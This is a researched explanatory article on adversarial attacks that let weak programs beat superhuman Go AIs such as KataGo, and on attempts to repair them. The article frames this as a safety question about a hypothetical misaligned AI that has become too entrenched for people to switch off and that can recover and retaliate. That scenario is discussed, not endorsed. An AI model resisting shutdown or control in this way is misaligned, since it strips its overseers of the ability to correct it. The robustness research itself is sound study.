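# Can a weaker AI defeat a stronger one by finding its blind spots?

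## What does it mean for a weaker agent to beat a stronger one?

Go is a board game in which two players compete for territory with black and white stones. Computer programs have played it better than any human since the late 2010s. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. But the program is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it held a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public server where it played over 2,300 games in a month.

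The Go result bears on a problem in AI safety. Suppose a powerful AI system, the incumbent, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and has become so entrenched that people can no longer simply switch it off. Someone later builds a second AI, the challenger, that shares human aims but is weaker overall, perhaps because the incumbent holds most of the computing power. If general strength decides the contest, the challenger loses. The Go result suggests that the challenger might instead win with an exploit, a strategy that works because of a specific flaw in one opponent. Whether it could do so depends on what "weaker" and "beat" mean.

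### Strength as an average

People who call one player stronger than another usually have results against many opponents in mind. The standard way to put a number on this is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Elo wanted an estimate of a player's current strength, computed from performance in competition with other players, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) recount in *On the Limitations of Elo*. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score in a game between them is

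E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A player who trails by 400 points expects 1/11, or about 0.09 per game, and a player who trails by 800 points expects 1/101, or about 0.01. After each game both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so an upset moves them a lot and a routine win hardly at all.

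AI researchers still rank systems this way. LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' preferences between pairs of them. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), it fits a close relative of the Elo model and reports the scores on Elo's scale. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, when it examines 512 positions per move, rates over 600 points above the top human. By the Elo formula, that human should expect to score two or three points in a hundred games against it. The beginner-level program beat a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

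That program's rating would depend on which games were counted. Its 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, but its games on the public server alone would place it among the beginners. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that when results do not fit Elo's single scale, the ratings that players settle at depend on how often each pair meets.

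*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings stop changing exactly when each player's predicted total score against the whole field equals the actual total. The ratings don't preserve how that total splits among individual opponents, so many different tables of results produce the same ratings. Because an exploit is a fact about one pairing, the ratings don't show it.

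The loss is complete when results are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle, because A's rating would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. If rock, paper and scissors are treated as three players, for example, they all receive the same Elo rating. Elo calculates the odds from the difference between two players' ratings, so it gives each an even chance against the others, although every pairing has a certain winner.

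Balduzzi and colleagues also examined a real cycle among the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a "value network" and the other a "policy network". Ratings fitted to eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of the cycle's three pairings.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Win rate the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 |
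| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 |

In many games, most results fit a single ranking without cycles, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, which is why sports from chess to basketball can use Elo ratings. But there are exceptions even in chess, the game for which Elo designed the system. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of the Elo model's assumption in human chess data. In Go, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, though the strategies in their construction play very weakly.

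A lower-rated player can also be the favourite against a higher-rated one when there is no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player cases where this happens. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the favourite against both, but B gets the higher rating because its many wins over C raise its average win rate to 70%, compared with A's 55%. An incumbent could be "stronger overall" in this sense, by winning by large margins on tasks that have little to do with the contest at hand.

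The game also matters. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) set language models against one another in chess, poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. GPT-5 mini came last at poker by a wide margin when the researchers counted chips, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These results don't necessarily form a cycle, because chips and match wins are different measures. Playing style may explain the 65%. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on nearly every hand it could, and Gemini folded to such raises more often than any other model, so GPT-5 mini should have won many small pots.

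### Winning without an exploit

A weaker player can also win without exploiting a flaw in the stronger one. One way is luck, since a player rated 400 Elo points lower still scores about one point in eleven. Another is choosing when to take risks in a short match. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) gives the example of a chess player with two styles, both of which lose more often than they win. The attacking style wins 45% of games and loses 55%, while the defensive style wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest. If she attacks in the first game of a two-game match, then defends after a win or attacks again after a loss, she wins the match with probability 0.38 and loses it with probability 0.30.

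In this example, her opponent's only flaw is never changing style. Anselmi and Gaujal show that if both of the weaker player's styles lose on average and neither guarantees a draw, her chance of winning the match approaches zero as the match gets longer. By contrast, an exploit keeps working as long as the opponent stays the same, and the Go program kept up its 97% win rate over a thousand games.

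A high win rate does not prove an exploit either, because the winner might be the better player. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which their program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat their program. They would have hesitated to call their result an attack if they had only trained a stronger Go player with less computation.

### Measuring how beatable an agent is

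Game theory can measure what ratings leave out, most cleanly in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A perfect player can guarantee at least this result on average against anyone. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this "perfect defence", since it does not lose on average even to an opponent who has tailored a strategy to it.

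*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of best response and exploitability. The best response to a player is the strategy that does best against that player's fixed strategy. The player's exploitability is the value of the game minus the player's average result against the best response. When the two sides have different roles, as White and Black do in chess, researchers average over both roles.

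Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Its value is 0, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against everybody. Suppose someone instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 per game. Always playing paper is therefore a best response, and the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25.

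Constant paper is a terrible strategy. It loses every game to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player it beats. Constant scissors in turn loses to the rock-heavy player. The three form a cycle, as do KataGo, the program that beats it, and the amateurs who beat that program.

How well an agent does on average doesn't determine how badly a particular opponent can beat it. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) ran 43 programs against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. PhasenBott gained 232 points per match on average but lost 112 to its toughest opponent. A program that chose at random lost almost nothing to any opponent, but it also gained nothing on average. The best program, Greenberg, gained 288 on average and never lost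 more than about 4, so a strong player doesn't have to have a weakness, at least in a game this small. The researchers then trained new agents against each program separately. On average, the 43 programs lost 316 points to their toughest existing opponent and 420 to the best of the newly trained agents, which shows that a record against known rivals can understate how beatable a player is.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard an agent's weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, since a best response beats either of them every time, but the winning line against the first is much harder to find. The researchers therefore propose measuring how much training an attacker needs. There are few alternatives in large games. Go has roughly 10^170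 positions, far too many for anyone to compute an exact best response, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent's way of playing stays fixed, the attacker can treat the opponent as part of the environment, and finding a good response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

### How a modern Go program works

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move. This mapping is the program's policy. The network also estimates the chance of winning from the position.

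Before each move, the program usually runs a tree search, in which it follows possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and chooses the move that does best. The number of positions it examines is called the number of visits, and more visits make it play better. The network learns by self-play, in which the program plays many games against copies of itself. Training shifts the policy towards the moves the search selected, and the win estimates towards the actual results.

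### Three claims that are easy to run together

The idea that a weaker AI could beat a stronger one through its blind spots combines three claims: the stronger agent has a flaw, a weaker agent can find it, and exploiting it is enough to win. Any of these can be true even if the next is false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Even without experiments, we can be almost certain that a strong agent has flaws in a game like Go. Wang and colleagues reason that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play is computationally out of reach. The same reasoning should apply to an AI that acts in the wider world, which is more complicated than a board game. But we can't infer from this what the flaws are like. A flaw might do the agent little harm, or only a stronger opponent might be able to exploit it.

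Whether a weaker agent can find a usable flaw has to be tested on each system, because the answer can differ. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo's weak spots to be hard to find, because self-play would already have exposed the easy ones and trained them away. The evidence has to come from an actual search, considered together with the resources and access it required. The Go researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, and the network stayed unchanged while they searched. A challenger might have neither advantage against an incumbent. It also matters that a long training process, which people designed and paid for, found the weakness and produced the beginner-level program that could exploit it. The program did not work out the weakness itself during a game.

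In Go, the rules make a win decisive, because the game ends and the loser cannot strike back. A contest with an entrenched AI has no referee and no final move. The incumbent might lose a data centre or an account and carry on from elsewhere, having learned how the attack worked. Such a contest is also unlikely to be a two-player zero-sum game, and *Student of Games* notes that the guarantees of game theory mean less outside that setting. A success against the incumbent is decisive only if it ends the incumbent's ability to recover or retaliate, which no win rate at Go can show. The evidence has to come from conflicts that continue after the first successful attack, such as computer intrusions and infections, where the victim can repair the damage and adapt.

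## How did a weak program beat superhuman Go programs?

The method behind the Go result came from experiments on simulated robots. For *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used agents that other researchers had trained by self-play to control simulated bodies in two-player contests. In one contest, a humanoid runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and otherwise a humanoid blocker wins. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. In such experiments, the agent under attack (here the runner) is called the victim, and the agent trained to beat it is called the adversary.

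The adversary fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without the adversary touching it. The adversary never learned to block or even stand up, but it won 86% of the rounds, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by giving it a constant, false reading of the opponent's position. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it won 99% of the time against the adversary. The adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw it do. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of rounds in this contest.

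The attack was less reliable in a sumo contest, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of rounds, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of rounds, less often than ordinary opponents did.

None of these victims was superhuman, as KataGo is, so their failures might have been a sign of mediocre training.

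### Just enough Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it. Players call a group dead when it can no longer escape capture, even if its stones are still on the board.

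A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. In the games against KataGo, each player got a point for each of their stones on the board and for every empty intersection in an area that bordered only their own stones. An empty area that touched both colours counted for nobody. White got an extra 6.5 points to make up for moving second.

### Training against a frozen opponent

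Wang and colleagues used only the outputs of KataGo's network, not its internal parameters. They started with a randomly initialized network much smaller than KataGo's and trained it with a modified version of KataGo's training process.

In self-play, a program trains on examples from both sides of every game. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

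The tree search had to change too. A program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would be predicting KataGo's moves with the network of a poor Go player. The researchers therefore made the search use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. This let the adversary plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo would make, even if a sensible opponent would not.

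The predictions were imperfect because they reproduced the move KataGo's network would choose without searching, while KataGo did search in the games that mattered most. Simulating that search at every step would have multiplied the computation by the number of positions KataGo examined, so the researchers mostly left the search out.

A random network loses practically every game against a superhuman program, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The researchers solved this with a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network from throughout training. The adversary began against an old version and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. For the adversary that eventually beat KataGo at superhuman settings, the researchers then let the newest network search, increasing the number of positions it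 examined per move from two to 131,072. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training process teaches a network to predict details such as which player will end up owning each point.

### Winning by passing

The first exploit this training produced was a way to end the game early. The adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, except for a few stones scattered across KataGo's area. KataGo passes while those stones are still there, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

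Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. Programs need an automatic scoring rule, and the one in these games removes only stones guaranteed to be dead. The scattered stones could still survive if KataGo stopped defending, so they stay on the board. KataGo's huge empty area therefore touches both colours and counts for neither player, while the adversary gets full credit for its corner.

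The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move in each game, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

The trick works much less well when KataGo searches. An early version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with nearly superhuman amounts of search. The researchers later reran the evaluations with settings closer to real matches. At eight visits per move, the adversary still won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search in full. But it won only 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits it could not exploit KataGo at all.

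Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because KataGo would have won under the scoring that people use. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reply that KataGo has no built-in notion of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. KataGo's developers had trained it on the computer rules more often than on any other set, and the researchers had switched off the optional features that make it pass in a more human way. KataGo did lose the game it was set up to play, but the objection limits what we can infer from the result. The adversary had found a gap between KataGo's judgement and the rule that decides who has won, and a contest without such a rule might have no similar gap.

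The trick was also easy to stop. The researchers added a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place, starting with a new random network for the adversary and a much earlier version of KataGo as its opponent. The adversary learned a different exploit, which works by capturing stones and does not depend on how the game is scored. It gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop, surrounds the loop from outside, and captures it.

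An expert player on the team analysed one typical game. The adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that most players would consider dead. It played most of its other stones near the edges, which left KataGo in control of the centre.

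KataGo's stones gradually surrounded the small group and joined into a loop. From move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves encircling that loop, using its apparently dead stones to help. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. After that, KataGo had lost both the loop and the game, though play continued for another 109 moves.

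KataGo does not detect that the loop is in danger. In a typical game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and lowers the estimate only when it is too late, often one move before the capture. The adversary's network gives less extreme estimates throughout, and they change more slowly.

The shape of the group seems to mislead KataGo. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the loop. This changed the score by at most a point and did not affect the best next moves or the safety of any group. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information travels around the loop, and so rates the group as very safe.

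The adversary needed long training to turn this misjudgement into a reliable win. After about 220 million training steps, it was already winning when KataGo played without search, by surrounding large groups that had few liberties left. Those traps closed too quickly to fool a program that looks ahead, and the adversary won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It settled on loops at around 270 million steps but still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. By then, its traps left more moves between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture.

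This flaw has outlasted the passing trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that new versions of the attack still beat KataGo after its developers added looped positions to its training.

### How much does search protect KataGo?

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake. If a realistic amount of search were enough to expose the trap, the attack would threaten only programs that play quickly. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the finished adversary, which examined 600 positions per move, against KataGo at several search settings.

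| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These results are for KataGo without the passing rule. With the rule and 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games, so the attack did not just exploit the patch.

Search clearly helps KataGo. The last two rows have small samples, and the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97% to 72% is too large to be chance. The researchers also took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had played a losing move at its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

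But the adversary adapted to search during its training. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 at lower settings, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time. Even 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. An opponent with far more computing power than the adversary could therefore still lose most of its games, at least when it used that power to look further ahead with the same faulty network.

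### Is the adversary just good at Go?

The adversary's losses to people suggest that it isn't a strong Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. These games were somewhat unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted KataGo's moves even though it was playing a person. The researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some versions of KataGo.

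The games against one of those versions, an early KataGo network, are better evidence than the human games. This network was much weaker than the latest one, so a generally strong player should have found it easier to beat. But as the adversary got better at beating the later networks without search, its win rate against the early one fell. The team's expert noticed that the early network, when far ahead, kept making unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happened to save the group that the adversary was trying to capture, so the network was harder to exploit partly because it played less efficiently.

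The adversary's strength lay in a learned routine for producing one kind of position, and unlike KataGo, it gained little from more search. Against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, the adversary did best when it examined 128 to 600. Examining more did not help and may have hurt.

Not every odd style of play would have found that routine. The researchers wrote simple programs that played random moves, filled in the edges of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves. The best won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. None did well against KataGo when it examined at least four positions per move, or against the version with the passing rule.

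The adversary lost some games because it was bad at Go. In all ten losses that the expert reviewed, it had built the loop, or a loop with one stone missing. In four of them it had a clear opportunity to capture the loop but let KataGo escape. Sometimes it delayed the capture because it had predicted KataGo's moves without allowing for KataGo's search. General weakness at the game may also have contributed. Even with a very effective exploit, a weak player needs some ordinary skill to complete the attack.

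### Other programs

At about the same time, a separate team at DeepMind, Timbers and colleagues, trained best responses to a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Their search, too, used the victim's network to predict its replies. They first trained directly against AlphaZero at 800 visits per move, and won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against another. The version that lost more often to the attack was the stronger player head-to-head, winning about 77% of games between the two.

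The DeepMind researchers made their attack much more effective with a curriculum, training first against AlphaZero at one visit per move and raising the number in steps to 800. Wang and colleagues report resulting win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best humans. Beating KataGo at 10 million visits is therefore more impressive, but the DeepMind result shows that KataGo was not the only program with a serious weakness.

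In both cases the attackers trained against the program they wanted to beat. A challenger might only be able to practise on a system that resembles its target, so it matters whether an exploit that beats one program also works against another. Wang and colleagues tested this by playing their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

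These win rates are low, but even the best human players would struggle to win one game in a hundred against such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. All three programs appear to share the flaw, but much of the adversary's skill in exploiting it was specific to KataGo.

All the programs in these experiments learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so a shared weakness is less surprising than it would be if they had been built in different ways. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

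### Human players

People can use the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur player on the research team, learned it by studying records of the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that had no connection to the team and was the strongest bot on a public Go server at the time. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they examined 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose.

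Pelrine followed the same plan in each game. The human offers a small group of stones as bait, and the program surrounds it, forming a loop. The human then surrounds the loop and makes its capture certain before the program reacts. The human also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The plan is general, so a person can adjust it to the opponent's moves. Other players have since used it to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

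Pelrine then gave the KataGo bot a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. The bot had that head start and far greater general skill than Pelrine, but it lost because it still misjudged loops.

The exploit was much easier to use than to discover. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and analysed games with KataGo since its release in 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had exploited either weakness. The researchers did not know that Go programs misjudged loops until their adversary had learned to use them to win.

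## Could the Go programs be repaired?

One hard-coded rule stopped the passing trick. The cyclic attack has no such simple fix, because a group that forms a loop is legal and often sound, so KataGo has to evaluate each loop individually. David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried to teach it to do this with extra training.

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. When Go players online found other kinds of loop that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

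Tom Tseng and four colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original attack, report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that a network repaired to resist the original adversary never lost to it. But Wang and colleagues had already trained that adversary further, against a network that had received five months of the repair training. It then won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

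Go ought to be one of the easier places to fix a flaw like this. Go programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well in a zero-sum game doesn't fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit. It was also clear what the programs needed to learn, since a person can explain to a novice in a few minutes how to defend against the cyclic attack. Tseng's team therefore tested three defences, beginning with Wu's.

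### Attacking the repaired program

The researchers attacked two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had spent more than twice as long training on loops. They used the original method but started from existing adversaries instead of random networks. The table compares the results of cyclic attacks on these networks with the earlier results. Each network faced an adversary trained specifically against it.

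| KataGo network | Time spent training on loops | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% |

The repair clearly helped when KataGo searched deeply. The unrepaired network lost most of its games even at 10 million visits, while the repaired network from December 2023 lost only 27% at 65,536 visits.

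The win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 75% as the repair goes on, but each row reflects a different adversary, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse at judging loops. Longer adversary training doesn't explain the rise either, because the adversary that beat the May 2024 network had trained for fewer steps than the one that beat its predecessor. Each win rate shows only how well one search for a weakness went, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of how beatable that network was.

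Wu also added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, between the last two tests. The next adversary got around this by building a larger, more oblong loop.

Another adversary found a weakness that did not involve loops. The researchers started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build loops, to encourage it to explore. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider that network superhuman.

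This "gift" attack depends on a rule called superko, which keeps games from going on forever by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids it here because it would recreate an earlier position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

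The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko, and its network's input marks every move that the rule makes illegal. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. Unlike the cyclic attacks, this one quickly becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu wanted KataGo to stay as strong as possible in ordinary games, so he kept the share of special positions small. The second defence prioritized robustness. The researchers started with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original adversary. They trained KataGo on games against a frozen copy of the adversary (18%) and against itself (the rest) until its win rate stopped improving. Then they trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. They ran this cycle nine times.

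In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary otherwise played very bad Go.

The attack also kept working. The ninth adversary beat the final version of KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary in the series used a loop, but the loops differed in position, size, and especially the shape of the small group inside. To a person, these variants look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

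The ninth adversary had trained against every version of KataGo along the way, but an outside attacker would see only the final one, so the researchers trained new adversaries against that version alone. One forms a long loop while leaving many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when KataGo searched deeply. In both cases, further training stopped helping. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the unrepaired KataGo when KataGo searched a little, it soon learned to win when KataGo searched much more.

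Nine rounds of repair had therefore made KataGo considerably harder for new adversaries to attack. But the flaw remained, since the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The new adversaries' failure at high visits shows that the remaining weakness was hard to find from scratch, though a longer or luckier search might have found it.

The repair also made the program weaker. The unrepaired 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. This training method gave up some strength to make the program harder to exploit, though in theory a Go program can be both strong and hard to exploit.

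Training against any fixed attack takes little compute, so a challenger that reveals its exploit to an incumbent capable of retraining should expect that exploit to stop working. A challenger that can search again may well find a variant that works, as the Go researchers did every time. But the researchers could run each repaired network as often as they liked, and the search got harder as the repairs accumulated.

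### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced the network with a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The programs vulnerable to loops were probably all built on convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this method fails when the group is large. A transformer can relate any two points on the board within one layer.

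The researchers used self-play to train a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network originally made for images. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it examines 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. They call it "just shy of superhuman" on their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The transformer-based Go program lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary, even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, beat the program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, slightly less often than it had beaten Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The program also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information has less distance to travel.

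Convolution alone therefore can't be the cause. The remaining possible causes are self-play training and deep learning in general, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

Some evidence suggests that a mixed design helps. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates conventional and transformer layers. It raised the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%, and its developers report that it handles circular groups better. Tseng and colleagues cite an earlier paper that found ResTNet more robust than a conventional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to some positions from the original attack.

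### What a full repair would take

Tseng and colleagues needed a standard for when a Go program counts as robust, and they proposed three.

A Go program is called human-robust if an ordinarily skilled person could not improve its results by taking over some of its moves. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, but the person gets no hindsight. To count against the program, the person must do substantially better than it, consistently and on purpose. This condition excludes beginners who happen to block an attack by wasting moves on capturing stones that are already dead, since they would lose this protection as they improved.

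The other two standards concern computing power. A program has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation. It has high inference-compute robustness if its results against an adversary improve quickly when it searches more.

None of the defended programs was human-robust, because they lost to attacks that people can stop. An amateur can stop the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop, and can stop the gift attack by not offering the gift. A human expert on the team also reproduced some of the attacks by hand against both the repaired KataGo networks and the transformer. The defences also fell short on training computation, since the successful attacks on the KataGo networks used a fraction of the computation that had gone into training those networks.

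More search protected the defended programs well against the gift attack and the attack that leaves stones in atari, but much less well against the strongest cyclic adversaries. The researchers compared how fast a program's win rate rose as it searched more with how fast it would rise against a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. The win rate rose clearly more slowly against the strongest adversaries than it would against the copy.

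The researchers suggest that a program might become fully robust by training on a large enough collection of attacks, since defending against any single attack takes little computation. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training against them in the nine-round experiment. Faster attack methods would allow many more rounds, and could also produce more varied attacks than a series of adversaries each developed from the previous one.

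The alternative is to change how the programs learn. Some methods train a program against a population of different strategies, or aim directly at play that no opponent can exploit. Training this way might expose the program to loops and remove the weakness without anyone pointing it out. The researchers also mention defences that update the program while an attacker is still probing it.

The researchers are not confident that any of this will work soon. They think a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes. They also conclude that attackers currently have the advantage, and that if strongly superhuman programs can't be made robust in a game as self-contained as Go, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks.

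Wu is similarly cautious in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because the features of a position can combine in so many ways. When two groups race to capture each other, the result can depend on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of the enclosed spaces, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. However many examples the training includes, some combination with a large enough loop will still fool the network. Wu observed that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

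### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. Volunteers donate the computing power for its main training run, which began in November 2020. By July 2026, KataGo's training site listed 944 networks from that run. The strongest was a large network that outside contributors had trained and released that April.

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the official networks were still receiving fixes for blind spots in 2025, and a privately tuned network released that April might lack some of them. The page also says that Go networks in general are weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races, which are the kinds of positions the cyclic attack exploits.

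KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers, though the playing program could not yet run them. That summer AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo had released transformer networks and that the service had switched to the strongest one. AI Sensei promised its customers fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

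Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these transformers, or against any KataGo network more recent than May 2024. The earlier transformer experiment is a reason to doubt that the new design alone removes the flaw. But the transformer in that experiment had far less training than KataGo's networks and no special training on loops, so we can't infer from its losses how often a new adversary would beat KataGo today.

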